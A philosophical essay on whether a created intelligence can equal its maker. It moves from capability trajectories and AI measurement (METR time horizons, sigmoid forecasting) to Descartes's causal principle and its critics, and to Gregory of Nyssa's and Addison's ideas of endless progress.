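# Can a created intelligence equal its creator?

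## What it means for a creation to equal its maker

Whether a created intelligence can equal its creator is an old question in theology, where it concerns God and the human soul. The same question comes up about parents and children, natural selection and the animals it has produced, and engineers and their programs that play games or write text. A *maker* is whatever brings an intelligence into being, and the *creation* is that intelligence. A maker need not be a person or have any purpose. People compare the two by their *capacity*, meaning what a being is able to do or know, as distinct from what it has done so far. A pianist may have the capacity to play a sonata that she has never played.

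### Three senses of "equal"

Two things can be equal only in a particular respect, and people who argue about whether a creation can equal its maker have meant at least three different respects. Evidence for equality in one is often poor evidence for equality in another.

Equality at a single task is the easiest to test, by giving maker and creation the same problems and comparing their scores. A pocket calculator equals or beats its designer at long division, but nobody concludes much from that. Even within one task, the score may leave something out. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby drew a distinction between beating and outplaying, so a machine might beat its designer without outplaying him. The AI researcher François Chollet has a broader worry, summarised in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), that test scores measure skill, which a developer with enough training data can produce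 without producing any general ability to reason.

General equality means doing as well across tasks as a whole, and judging it requires a list of tasks and a rule for combining the scores. Suppose the maker scores 100 at chess and 100 at languages, while the creation scores 300 at chess and 20 at languages. The creation is well ahead on average, with 160 to the maker's 100, but it fails if it must do at least as well at every task. Real systems have been uneven in this way. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which sets the bar for artificial general intelligence at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", found that AI systems of the time were narrower than educated people overall but far better at some tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) has five levels of generality, with the top one reserved for a system that can do the whole range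 of human cognitive tasks.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so a human adult is a poor standard of generality. That seems right about generality, but it matters less to whether a creation equals its maker, because that comparison covers only the tasks the maker can do, however narrow their range.

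In the remaining sense, *identity of kind*, maker and creation belong to one kind and so share the same limits. A newborn is her mother's equal in this sense, although her mother is better at nearly everything. A program might match its maker at every task anyone has tried and still be a different kind of thing, with a different *ceiling*, the level of capacity that a being cannot pass however long it develops. Equal performance today therefore does not show how far either could develop.

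### Three ways of making

A designer plans the parts of a creation and what each one does, so a good clockmaker can explain why every wheel is there. Much of the resistance to the idea that a creation could equal its maker comes from thinking of creation this way, since it is hard to see how a plan could hold more than the planner put in. But plans have consequences that their planners have not worked out, so thinking of creation as planning is not enough to rule out equality.

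Parents can have children without knowing how to design them. A mother does not need to know how to wire a visual cortex for her child to have one. She passes on the traits of her species, including many she does not understand.

A trainer or selector sets up a test and a process that favours whatever does better on it. *Selection* means producing many variants and keeping those that pass. Training, in present AI systems, usually means adjusting one system in very many small steps. The maker may not understand how the resulting creation works, and natural selection makes things without any understanding at all. The maker shapes the creation through the test and through whatever material the creation learned from.

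The differences matter because, of the three, only begetting ensures that a creation is the same kind of thing as its maker. The claim that a designed or trained creation shares its maker's limits therefore needs a separate argument. Many creations have a mixed origin. Parents, for example, beget a child and then spend two decades training her.

### The child who grows up to equal a parent

Most arguments that a creation will equal its maker need two assumptions. One is identity of kind, which implies that the creation can reach at least the level its maker has already reached. The other is that the creation's *trajectory*, the path of its capacity over time compared with its maker's, is favourable. Identity of kind makes equality possible but does not guarantee it, and without identity of kind a rising trajectory may level off at a limit nobody has seen yet. Someone who knew the whole trajectory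 would not need identity of kind, at least to establish equality at a task, but people see only the beginning and use identity of kind to fill in the rest.

A growing child is the familiar case in which both assumptions hold. A one-year-old can do almost nothing that her mother can do, but everyone expects her to catch up within about twenty years. Latter-day Saint writers apply the same reasoning to God and his children. People expect the child to catch up because billions of earlier children have grown up and stopped at adult size. Her own growth so far would be a poor guide. An infant roughly triples its weight in the first year, from perhaps 3.5 kilograms to 10.5, and if it kept tripling every year, it would weigh over 280 kilograms on its fourth birthday.

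*The Ape and the Child* (Kellogg and Kellogg, 1933) describes an experiment that separates early growth from knowledge of the species. For nine months the Kelloggs raised a baby chimpanzee, Gua, in their home with their son Donald, who was about two and a half months older, and treated both as human children. One of their many measures was the number of spoken words and phrases to which each gave a distinct response. By the second month Gua responded to 7 and Donald to 2. She led 14 to 8 by the fourth month and 21 to 20 by the fifth. Donald then passed her, leading 32 to 28 by the sixth month and 68 to 58 at the end of the experiment.

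The first four months of counts alone gave reason to expect the chimpanzee to stay ahead, since her lead had grown from 5 to 6. But the counts are rough. The Kelloggs attributed part of Gua's early lead to her being more active and obedient, and they thought their recording method undercounted whichever of the two was learning faster, which by the end was Donald. The measurements showed little difference in speech. Gua never learned to say "papa" despite months of daily drill, and Donald never had more than three words in any one month. The Kelloggs concluded that an unprejudiced observer should consider the ape as likely to stay ahead in many respects as the child was to overtake her.

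This was a fair reading of nine months of measurements. But almost anyone could predict whether Gua or Donald would be able to hold a conversation at twenty, based on what adult chimpanzees and adult humans are like rather than on anything the two did as infants.

Knowing that a child belongs to the same species as her parent is of limited use in predicting whether she will equal that parent. The daughter of a great mathematician has the same human limits as her mother, but she will probably not become a great mathematician. Belonging to the same species makes it possible for a child to equal a parent, but makes it likely only when the parent is fairly ordinary. It also restricts how far the child can surpass the parent, since the same limits apply to both.

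### Four trajectories

Put the maker at 100 on some scale of capacity and the creation at 10, and let time run in equal steps.

If the maker's level stays at 100 while the creation's starts at 10 and rises by 10 at each step, the creation's level after *n* steps is 10 + 10*n*. It equals the maker's level at step 9 and passes it at step 10, when it reaches 110. This is a *crossing*, in which the creation reaches the maker's level and may pass it.

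If the creation halves the remaining gap at each step, the gap after *n* steps is 90/2ⁿ. It shrinks from 90 to 45, 22.5, 11.25 and so on, down to about 0.09 after ten steps. This is an *endless approach*, because the gap never reaches zero. No examination would detect a difference of 0.09, so the creation has practically reached equality at a task. Someone who believes that the maker is perfect, and that falling slightly short of perfection is still falling short, will not accept this as equality.

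If both add 10 per step, the gap stays at 90 forever. This is a *constant gap*. But the ratio of the creation's capacity to the maker's still tends to 1, rising from 10 per cent at the start to 55 per cent at step 10 and about 99 per cent at step 1,000.

In the final case, the creation has a ceiling of 60. It adds 10 a step as before, reaches 60 at step 5 and stays there, 40 short of the maker.

| Creation / maker | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 9 | Step 10 |
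|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 10 / 100 | 20 / 100 | 60 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 110 / 100 |
| Endless approach | 10 / 100 | 55 / 100 | 97.19 / 100 | 99.82 / 100 | 99.91 / 100 |
| Constant gap | 10 / 100 | 20 / 110 | 60 / 150 | 100 / 190 | 110 / 200 |
| Ceiling at 60 | 10 / 100 | 20 / 100 | 60 / 100 | 60 / 100 | 60 / 100 |

When the gap stays constant, "equalling its maker" is ambiguous. At step 9 the creation reaches 100, the maker's level when it made the creation, but the maker has advanced since then and is as far ahead as ever.

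The names also depend on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the distance between two beings depends on their ratio, so the constant-gap pair draws ever closer without meeting, and the same history counts as an endless approach. But no change of scale that preserves the order of better and worse can turn it into a crossing, so whether the creation ever equals its maker is a more robust question than how the gap changes over time.

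The problem of scale arises in real measurements of AI systems. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, rates a system by its time horizon, which is the length of software task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human professional takes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the results of 26 systems on 228 tasks and finds that tasks taking a human 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks taking 2 minutes. An increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

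### What early growth leaves open

On three of the four trajectories (the crossing, the constant gap and the ceiling at 60), the creation's numbers up to step 5 are 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Measuring the maker as well would identify the constant gap, but no measurement made by step 5 could separate the crossing from the ceiling. A slower endless approach, in which the creation closes a ninth of the gap at each step, can also look similar for a while. Its first numbers are 10, 20, 28.9 and 36.8, and a measuring error of a few points would hide the difference.

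This is not a trick of straight lines. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, showed that it afflicts sigmoids, the S-shaped curves that speed up, pass a turning point and level off at a ceiling. The rate of growth of such a curve is

*y*′ = *k* · *H*(*y*) · *y*

where *y* is the current level, *k* is the initial growth rate and *H* is a damping factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. Early readings give a good estimate of *k* and a very poor one of *H*, which has barely moved from 1. In one family of their curves *H* stays at exactly 1 until *y* is half the ceiling. Take two creations from that family with the same growth rate, both starting at 10, one with a ceiling of 60 and the other with a ceiling of 600. They grow identically until they reach 30, and infinitely many perfect measurements before that point would not distinguish them.

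Analysts who fit an S-curve to growth before its turning point tend to put the ceiling near twice the current level, whatever the true ceiling is. If a creation is at 30, they are apt to report a ceiling near 60. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of M. King Hubbert, who forecast in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but production went on rising. According to *Forecasting* (2020), some forecasters trust no estimate of a final level made before the midpoint of the curve. An analyst working from early data can therefore miss a real ceiling by extending the growth, or report a false one by fitting an S-curve.

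Sandberg and colleagues' main remedy is to use knowledge of the thing that is growing. A disease cannot infect more people than there are, so we know an upper limit on the curve before it appears in the data. Similarly, we can estimate a child's limits from what we know about adults of its species. The first creation of a new kind has no grown-up predecessors, so we have to estimate its ceiling from how it works or from what its maker gave it.

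METR's analysts fitted an exponential to their measurements, with the time horizon doubling every seven months from 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fits a sigmoid to METR's figures for 15 leading systems and gets a turning point of 6 June 2025, before the paper was written. The paper also presents a model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for the newer technique of training it to reason step by step. This model levels off too, but its projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026. The paper claims only that a plateau is plausible, and grants that the data alone cannot rule out either exponential growth or a plateau.

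The series, as Nguyen and Fithian reproduce it, was still rising exponentially when it ended in May 2026. This is evidence against the single sigmoid, under which growth should have been slowing for almost a year. It provides little evidence for or against the two-part model, because the series ends about two months before that model diverges from the exponential.

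## Must a cause contain what it gives? Descartes and his critics

Early measurements of a creation rarely show how intelligent it can become, so philosophers have looked for a way to know the limit in advance. The oldest candidate is the *causal principle*, which says that a cause must have at least as much reality or perfection as its effect. If the principle holds, and if intelligence is a perfection of the relevant sort, a creation cannot be more intelligent than its maker.

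Some everyday cases fit the principle, such as a jug, which cannot pour out more water than it holds. Others seem not to, since one match can burn down a forest. Much of the dispute is about whether the maker of a mind can pass on only what it already has, like the jug, or can start a process that produces more, like the match.

### Proclus and the descending scale

Proclus (412–485), who headed the Platonic school in Athens, defended a stronger version of the principle than the one that later became standard. He held that a producer always exceeds its product, so the two "can never be simply the same with each other and equal in power" (*Elements of Theology, Proposition 28*, translation posted by the blogger readoldthings, 2024).

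The proof comes earlier, in proposition 7, which readoldthings also posted. Proclus first supposes that the product equals its producer. Either it can produce something in turn or it cannot. If it cannot, it lacks a power that its producer has, so the two are not equal. If it can, and everything produces its own equal, then all beings are equal, which Proclus took to be plainly false. If it produces only something lesser, it falls short of its producer, which made an equal. He then supposes that the product is superior. In that case the producer has the power to confer a higher level than its own, and since everything desires the good, it would have conferred that level on itself first.

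The argument against equality overlooks separate lines of descent. Humans have produced humans for thousands of generations, and horses are still not human. Proclus could dismiss such cases only because he believed that everything descends from a single source, first intellect, then soul, then bodies. He was trying to explain why the later stages are worse. The argument against superiority assumes that whoever can make a thing with some power can also acquire that power. A lens grinder can make a telescope that shows the moons of Jupiter, but he cannot give his own eyes the same power.

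Proclus holds that something is lost at every step of production, and a story in the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b) illustrates such a loss. In the Posen Library's translation, *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), the sage Rava teaches that the righteous could create a world if they wished, citing a verse from Isaiah about the sins that separate people from God. Rava then creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to dust. Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, calls the man a golem in the version on its *Robot* page. The man lacks the power of speech that God gave Rava. But two other rabbis in the same passage create a calf every Sabbath eve and eat it, so their creation apparently lacks nothing that a calf needs.

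### Aquinas and begetting

Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) kept the idea that a cause contains what it gives but dropped the requirement that it be superior to its effect. In the *Summa Theologiae* (part I, question 4), he argued that a cause can have the perfection of its effect in two ways. A cause of the same kind as its effect has the perfection in the same form, as when a human begets a human. A cause of a different kind has it in a higher form, as he thought the sun has the perfections of the things its heat generates on earth.

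So Aquinas allowed a creation to equal its cause when the two are of the same kind. This seems right about parents and children, but it supports equality between intelligences less than it first appears to, because Aquinas also held that God creates each rational soul directly and that parents do not pass it on with the body. A daughter's intellect equals her mother's in kind, but on his account God made it, not her mother, and God is far above them both.

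### The argument of the Third Meditation

In his *Meditations* of 1641, Descartes used the causal principle to prove that God exists. By the Third Meditation he had resolved to doubt everything he could and was certain only that he existed and was thinking. He couldn't assume that an outside world existed, so he started with the ideas in his own mind, and to argue from them he had to distinguish two kinds of reality.

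*Formal reality* is the reality a thing has because it exists, and *objective reality* is the reality an idea has because of what it represents, which is nearly the opposite of what "objective" means today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Theory of Ideas* illustrates the difference with the sun and Pegasus. The sun has formal reality and Pegasus has none, but the ideas of both have objective reality. Each idea also has some formal reality, as a thought that someone is having.

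Both kinds of reality come in three degrees, and what depends on what fixes the order.

| Degree | Examples | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Mode (a way in which a substance exists) | A shape, an idea | A finite substance |
| Finite substance | A stone, a human mind | An infinite substance |
| Infinite substance | God | Nothing else |

As an event in someone's mind, every idea is a mode and so has the lowest degree of formal reality. What it represents can have any degree. The idea of God is a passing thought that represents an infinite substance, and the proof turns on this mismatch:

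1. The "efficient and total cause" of anything has at least as much reality as the effect. An efficient cause is one that brings the effect about. The effect has nowhere else to get its reality, and a cause cannot give what it does not have.
2. The same goes for what ideas represent. Existing only as the content of an idea is a faint way of existing, but it is not nothing, so it cannot come from nothing.
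3. One idea may come from another, but the series has to end in a cause with at least as much formal reality as the idea has objective reality.
4. Descartes has an idea of an infinite substance.
5. He is a finite substance, so he cannot be the source of that idea.
6. Therefore an infinite substance exists.

Step 1 does not require the cause to resemble the effect. For Descartes, a cause can have a property *formally*, in the way the effect has it, or *eminently*, by having something greater that can take its place. The *Lecture Supplement on Descartes* borrows an illustration from the scholar Jean-Marie Beyssade, in which a beggar receives three coins. A poor man with three coins in his purse has them formally, while a banker with far more than that in his account has them eminently, and either can give them.

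Descartes then argued for the same conclusion by asking who had made him. He reasoned that he could not have made himself, since he would then have given himself every perfection he could think of, which is close to Proclus's reason why nothing makes its superior. He also ruled out his parents, because they had prepared the matter in which his mind was lodged but had not produced him as a thinking thing. Since he did not think that parents make minds, his argument does not support reasoning from parents and children to makers and creations generally.

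*Causal Principles, Degrees of Reality, and the Priority of the Infinite* (2020) reports that commentators usually judge the proof a failure because they doubt its premises rather than its logic. One of the premises they doubt is the causal principle as applied to ideas. Even if the principle is true, it might not limit what a human maker can create.

### What the principle rules out

A slow schoolboy, Archimedes and an angel (if there are angels) are all finite substances, so they have the same degree of reality, however much they differ in ability. Descartes's principle therefore bars a finite maker from producing an infinite being, but it does not bar a human from making a mind abler than any human, since that mind would also be finite.

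Descartes came close to this question when he wondered whether he might be potentially infinite himself. His knowledge was gradually increasing, and he saw no reason why it should not increase forever. He answered that gradual increase is a sure sign of imperfection, and that knowledge which can always grow further is never actually infinite. This explains why a created mind that keeps learning would never equal an infinite maker. But if the maker is finite, knowledge that increased without bound would eventually pass any finite level, including the maker's.

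Descartes also used a stricter version of the principle, which is more of a threat to human makers. In reply to Johannes Caterus, the Dutch priest who wrote the First Objections, he discussed someone who has the idea of a very intricate machine. He argued that the intricacy must have a cause. Perhaps the person has seen such a machine, knows a great deal of mechanics, or is clever enough to have invented it unaided. Ignorance of mechanics could not explain it. Here Descartes applied the principle within a single degree, since a crude machine and an intricate one are equally finite. One of the axioms he later set out for his critics is just as strict, requiring that a thing's first and adequate cause have, formally or eminently, whatever perfection the thing has.

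On this version, if a chess program beats its programmer, its cause must already contain the program's skill. The programmer does not have that skill formally, or he would not lose. He may have it eminently, but Descartes was not consistent about what that requires. When he asked whether his mind could be the source of his ideas of shape and motion, he thought it might contain these eminently simply because they are modes and he is a substance. Skill at chess is also a mode, so by that standard any substance contains it eminently, including a stone. The standard is higher in his machine example, where the inventor needs enough intelligence to devise the machine. But a programmer whose program beats him evidently meets that standard, since he wrote the program. The principle then says only that a cause must be able to produce what it produces, which is true but does not stop a creation from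 surpassing its creator.

Descartes offered no measure by which an inventor's intelligence must exceed the machine's, and one of his concessions makes it harder for a defender to supply one. His critics pointed out that humans can form the idea of an angel, a being more perfect than themselves, without any angel putting it there. He agreed, and explained that people can assemble it from their ideas of God and of a human being. On his account, then, a mind can conceive of a finite mind above its own, although it draws partly on its idea of God to do so.

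Descartes had another reason to deny that humans can make minds. In *Objections I and II, and Replies*, he argued that anything able to keep another substance in existence must be able to keep itself in existence, and he found no such power in himself. This argument would rule out human-made minds of any ability, but it has force only for someone who thinks that a mind is a separate substance and not, say, something that a suitably arranged body does.

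### Flies, degrees of reality and a house

The Second Objections, written chiefly by the friar Marin Mersenne, attack the principle with an example. Sun, rain and earth have no life, the critics wrote, but flies and plants come from them, and life is nobler than anything merely bodily. They concluded that an effect can get from its cause a perfection that the cause did not have.

Descartes had two answers. The first was that animals have no reason, so lifeless bodies certainly have whatever perfections animals have. The second was that if animals do have something more, then sun, rain and earth are not their adequate causes, and something else must have contributed. He thought it irrational to doubt an evident principle just because nobody had found the missing cause.

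Descartes was right about the flies. In 1668 the physician Francesco Redi showed that maggots do not appear in meat if flies cannot reach it to lay eggs. But Descartes's answer would have worked equally well if Redi had found the opposite. If someone treats every apparent counterexample as proof of a hidden cause, no evidence can count against the principle, and they cannot then use it to predict what a particular maker will be unable to make.

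Long afterward, the Jesuit Charles Coppens used the same reasoning in *Logic and Mental Philosophy* to argue that living things cannot originate from lifeless ones. An effect cannot be superior to its cause, he wrote, and life is superior to all the powers of lifeless bodies "no matter how these be combined". His argument depends on that last clause, which he supported by observing that living things do what lifeless things do not. This shows that the two differ, but leaves open whether the right combination of lifeless parts would be alive. Natural selection, which produces abler animals from less able ones, has since become the standard counterexample to the principle that an effect cannot be superior to its cause.

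In the Third Objections, Thomas Hobbes asked what it could mean to have more reality, and whether one thing can be more of a thing than another. Descartes replied that a substance is more of a thing than a mode, and an infinite, independent substance more than a finite, dependent one. He also placed incomplete substances between modes and complete substances, but he did not assign different degrees of reality to different human minds. His reply gives the degrees a fairly clear meaning, since a dent depends on a piece of metal but the metal does not depend on the dent. But dependence has little to do with ability. An unborn child depends on her mother for everything, yet she may grow up to be a much better mathematician than her mother. The reply therefore answers Hobbes's question in a way that makes the degrees useless for ranking intelligences.

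Pierre Gassendi, who wrote the Fifth Objections, accepted that an effect gets its reality from somewhere but denied that this reality must come from the efficient cause. He argued that a builder gives a house its reality without having that reality in himself, because he takes the materials from elsewhere and passes them on. If the house has to exist beforehand in anything, it exists in the stone and timber.

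Descartes replied to Gassendi in *Objections V and Replies* that form turns a heap of stone into a house. Since the form was never in the stone, he argued, it can only have come from the efficient cause. This is a good reply for a house built to a plan, because the architect had the arrangement in mind before anyone laid a stone. It does not apply to someone who trains a program without planning its arrangement, since at least part of the form then comes from something other than the trainer.

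### Locke on matter, and Hume on causes in general

John Locke defended a narrower principle, about thought alone, in *An Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He argued in book IV, chapter 10 that something must have existed from eternity, because a being cannot come from nothing. Thinking beings exist now. Matter without thought, however finely divided and however its particles collided, could not produce thought, any more than matter could come from nothing. So the eternal being must think. It must also have at least all the perfections that appear later, since it could not otherwise have given them.

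Locke's argument does not allow an engineer to make a thinking machine, even though she herself thinks. She only moves matter about, and Locke held that rearranging unthinking particles adds nothing except new relations of position. Earlier in the *Essay* he granted that God could, for all we know, give some suitably arranged matter the power of thought, but then the thought would come from God and not from the engineer.

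Locke's claim about arrangement is more plausible for conscious experience than for the ability to perform a task. In the 1640s Blaise Pascal built a machine whose wheels carried out addition, though no single wheel could add. Its ability to add came entirely from how its parts were shaped and placed. Locke could reply that the machine does not understand sums, and many people would agree. But a creation equals its maker at a task if it performs the task equally well, and Locke's argument does not limit how well a creation can perform.

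David Hume attacked the reasoning behind all these principles. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that nobody can discover what a thing will cause by examining the idea of it. We learn from experience that fire burns and bread nourishes, and before that experience we could have imagined any other result without contradiction. Judging by reason alone, "any thing may produce any thing". Hume concluded that matter in motion may well be a cause of thought, because changes in the body regularly accompany changes in what a person thinks and feels, and such regularity is the only kind of evidence we ever have that one thing causes another.

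Hume also had an answer to the claim that anything in the effect beyond what the cause contains would have to come from nothing. He gave it while discussing the proof that every event has a cause. Philosophers had argued that an uncaused thing would have nothing as its cause, and Hume replied that denying that a thing has a cause does not mean naming "nothing" as its cause. A similar confusion affects Descartes's first step. If a cause produces a perfection that it lacks, the perfection still comes about because of that cause, and nobody has shown that a cause can produce something only by transferring it.

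This objection seems to me the most damaging, because it removes the support for the principle without relying on any disputed example. It does not show that creations ever surpass their makers. On Hume's view, we could still discover from experience a law that makers always exceed what they make. But that law would need evidence, and children who are better at arithmetic than both their parents count against it.

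### The designer's share

Descartes could have accounted for even these children, because his principle concerns the *total* cause. A parent is at most part of the total cause of a child's arithmetic, which also includes her teachers, her textbooks, the Indian mathematicians who worked out the numerals she uses and, on Descartes's view, God, who made her mind.

If a child scores 130 on some scale of arithmetical ability and the parents score 100, the principle, taken strictly, requires the total cause to contain at least 130, formally or eminently. It doesn't require any particular score of the parents, who could just as well score 5. Because the principle concerns the total cause, a defender can answer the examples of the fly, the house and the child by pointing to some further contributor. But the principle then sets no limit on what a maker can produce as one contributor among several,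 which is the position of every human maker. An engineer, for example, does not supply the laws of physics, the properties of silicon or the mathematics that others proved before her.

Descartes considered whether several partial causes might have produced him together, each supplying the idea of a different divine perfection. He rejected this because the unity of God's perfections is itself a perfection, and separate causes could not have supplied the idea of that unity. This reason applies only to God, since a chess program has no such unity and could get its openings from one source and its endgames from another.

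The principle limits designers only if the designer supplies every perfection the creation has. Theologians who believe that God creates from nothing accept this about God, so the principle gives them a definite result. This assumption is false of human designers, because they don't supply what their materials contribute. People who still find the principle attractive usually restate it as the claim that a designer cannot put more information into a creation than the designer has.

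## Endless progress without equality: Gregory of Nyssa and Joseph Addison

Descartes treated gradual increase as a sure sign of imperfection. More than twelve centuries earlier, Gregory of Nyssa (c. 335–c. 395), a bishop in Cappadocia, now part of Turkey, thought that growing forever was the only perfection a creature could have. Like Descartes, he thought that such a creature would never become infinite. Scholars call his doctrine of endless growth *epektasis*, from a Greek word for stretching forward that Paul uses when he compares his life to a race.

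### Gregory's argument

Gregory set the doctrine out in *The Life of Moses*, which, according to *Imagine That* (2016), he wrote for a young monk named Caesarius who had asked how to attain perfection. In the extracts that Foster and Smith reprint, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only its opposite can limit a good thing, as death limits life and darkness limits light.
2. God is goodness itself, and nothing in him is opposed to goodness.
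3. So God's goodness has no limit.
4. Whoever pursues virtue is sharing in God's goodness.
5. People who know what is good want to share in it, and since it has no limit, their desire has no stopping place.
6. So nobody can finish becoming good.

Gregory contrasted virtue with the number ten, which is complete because it has a beginning and an end. He saw that his conclusion was hard to reconcile with Jesus's command to be perfect as God is perfect. He answered that even a part of such a good is a great gain, and that human perfection may consist in "its very growth in goodness".

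Gregory found the same idea in the story of Moses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gregory of Nyssa* recounts how Moses meets God first in the light of the burning bush, then in darkness on Mount Sinai, and finally from a cleft in a rock, where God covers Moses's eyes while passing and lets him see only God's back. Moses never gets the full sight he asked for, but Gregory thought God granted the request in this way, because a longing for something infinite can only be satisfied by continuing toward it.

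The Byzantine Anglo-Catholic's *Gregory of Nyssa and Epektasis* (2012) points out that philosophers in Plato's tradition regarded stability as perfection. A creature's tendency to change therefore counted as a flaw, but Gregory saw it as an advantage. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Nyssa on perfection*, he told his readers not to be distressed by their tendency to change, because they could use it to keep improving.

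The first step of the argument is the weakest. Someone who gets every word right on a spelling test can't improve her score, even though no bad spelling is holding her back. *Moses and the Vision of God* gives another of Gregory's reasons for thinking that God is infinite, which is that if God had limits, we would have to consider what lay beyond them. This is true of a field, which has something beyond its fence, but nothing lies beyond a perfect score. Gregory needed to show that goodness is more like the field than the spelling test.

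### The glass in the ocean

Even if God's goodness has no limit, a creature's share in it might be limited. *Imagine That* compares the soul to a glass that is sunk in a limitless ocean and soon fills. A soul with finite powers might likewise come to know and love God as fully as it can, and then stop growing.

Gregory answered that the capacity grows as it is filled, because activity directed towards virtue increases the power to act instead of wearing it out. His doctrine of endless progress depends on this claim, but ordinary experience supports only part of it. Practice increases many capacities, but usually not forever. A runner, for example, gets faster with training for some years and then stops improving.

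*Imagine That* raises a further difficulty for the idea that the soul might contain a rule for growing without limit, like the rule that generates 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. The series the rule defines is already infinite, and no number in it ever gets bigger, so nothing seems to be making progress. This objection looks mistaken, because a child's height passes through a series of numbers, and the child grows although none of the numbers does. Likewise, a soul that follows the rule moves from 2 to 4 to 6 and never reaches infinity.

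### Addison's argument for immortality

The English essayist Joseph Addison (1672–1719) used endless progress to argue that the soul is immortal. His essay appeared on 7 July 1711 as number 111 of *The Spectator*, a London daily. Addison did not remember seeing anyone else develop the argument.

Addison wrote that an animal reaches the limit of its powers in a few years and would be no different if it lived ten thousand more. The human soul, he argued, can keep gaining knowledge and virtue without limit, but death comes when it has barely begun. He concluded that the soul must outlive the body, because a wise God would not give people such abilities without the time to use them. He granted that if human powers developed fully and then stopped growing, he could imagine the soul ceasing to exist.

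The argument works only if the soul's progress has no limit, and Addison's only evidence was that nobody had seen one. He could see animals stop developing, but people die while they are still able to learn, so he could not tell whether they too would stop if they lived for ten thousand years. He even wrote that nobody lives long enough to take in "his full measure of knowledge", which suggests that there is such a measure. If reaching it takes a thousand years, a God who wastes nothing has reason to give each soul a thousand years, but not eternity.

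A correspondent who signed himself T. D. called this "a good presumptive argument" and added an argument from desire. He wrote that people always want something further on, like a traveller in the Alps who expects each hill to be the last and finds more beyond it. But the comparison works against him, because the Alps have a highest summit and a traveller who keeps walking will eventually come down onto a plain. The traveller's past mistakes give him some reason to expect another hill, but not infinitely many.

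It is also doubtful that human powers show no limit. In an essay from *The Pleasures of the Imagination* dated 2 July 1712, Addison admitted that the imagination fails with very large and very small things. He suggested that the brain might not have enough room for them, and he thought that the soul would probably do far better after death. He may be right, but anyone can explain away any observed limit like this, much as Descartes explained away the flies. If a brain can hold back a human soul, then a dog's early plateau may also show only that its brain is small, and Addison loses his contrast between animals and people.

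Addison's premise that God wastes no ability is also doubtful, because an oak drops thousands of acorns that could become oaks, and very few do. Addison could reply that God cares more about souls than acorns, but then the argument for immortality rests on God's care for people, and their progress adds little to it.

Immanuel Kant later argued for immortality without relying on observations of how people develop. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that morality demands a perfection that people can only pursue endlessly. Since people must be able to do what they ought to, an endless pursuit must be possible. This avoids Addison's problem, but only for someone who accepts that morality demands perfection.

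### The cherub and the asymptote

Addison compared the soul's progress with that of a cherub, one of the higher angels. The cherub now looks like a god to a human soul, but he knows that the soul will one day be as perfect as he is now, and will later rise as far above that level as she is now below it. He will have advanced in the meantime, and so he preserves "his distance and superiority".

If the soul starts at 10 and the cherub at 90, and each gains 10 at every step, the soul reaches 90 at step 8, when the cherub is at 170. At step 16 she is at 170, as far above 90 as she was once below it, and he is at 250. Because the gap stays at 80, the soul can pass any level the cherub has already reached but never catches up with him.

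For this, Addison needed the soul's gains to add up without limit. Endless progress alone would not be enough, because if the soul gained 10, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, she would improve forever without reaching 30.

When Addison turned from the cherub to God, he compared the soul to "one of those mathematical lines" that draw nearer to another line forever but cannot touch it. An editor's note to Addison's *No. 111* identifies these lines as the asymptotes of the hyperbola. For example, the curve *y* = 1/*x* is a hyperbola with the horizontal axis as an asymptote. The curve is 0.1 above the axis at *x* = 10 and 0.001 above it at *x* = 1,000, and it keeps getting closer without ever reaching it.

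If the soul approaches God in this way, then God's perfection is at a finite height. Suppose that height is 100, and that the soul and the cherub each halve their remaining distance from it at every step.

| Step | Soul | Cherub | Cherub's lead | Soul's distance from God |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| 1 | 55 | 95 | 40 | 45 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 97.5 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 88.75 | 98.75 | 10 | 11.25 |
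| 4 | 94.375 | 99.375 | 5 | 5.625 |

The soul still passes the cherub's original level at step 4. But the cherub's lead keeps shrinking, so he preserves his superiority but not his distance.

If God's perfection is infinite, on the other hand, the soul never gets any closer to him. She falls infinitely short whether her perfection is 10 or ten million, because subtracting a finite number from infinity leaves infinity. Addison's image therefore brings the soul closer to God than the doctrine of an infinite God allows. She never equals God in either version, but in Addison's she can come within a millionth part of his perfection instead of remaining infinitely below him.

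A defender of the image could change the scale. Let *m* be the soul's level on a scale with no upper limit, and define her likeness to God as *m*/(*m* + 1). Her likeness is about 0.91 when *m* is 10 and about 0.999 when *m* is 1,000. As *m* grows, it approaches an asymptote at 1, the value we would assign to an infinite being. As with the constant gap, the choice of scale determines whether she gets close to God, but she never equals him whichever scale we use.

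Gregory avoided the difficulty when he described Moses as forever climbing the ladder that Jacob saw. A climber can know how far he has come without knowing how far he has left to go, or whether that distance is finite.

### Created and uncreated

Classical Christian thinkers had a second reason to deny that a soul could equal God, since God created the soul and is himself uncreated. This division between created and uncreated was at stake in a fourth-century dispute about Christ. Arius taught that Christ was the oldest and most perfect of created beings. His opponents, including Gregory and Bishop Athanasius of Alexandria, held that the Son is fully God and therefore cannot be a creature, however perfect. In their view, the Father begets the Son rather than making him, so the two have the same substance. They therefore accepted that something that comes from God can equal him, but only if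 he begets it, and they held that God makes human beings rather than begetting them.

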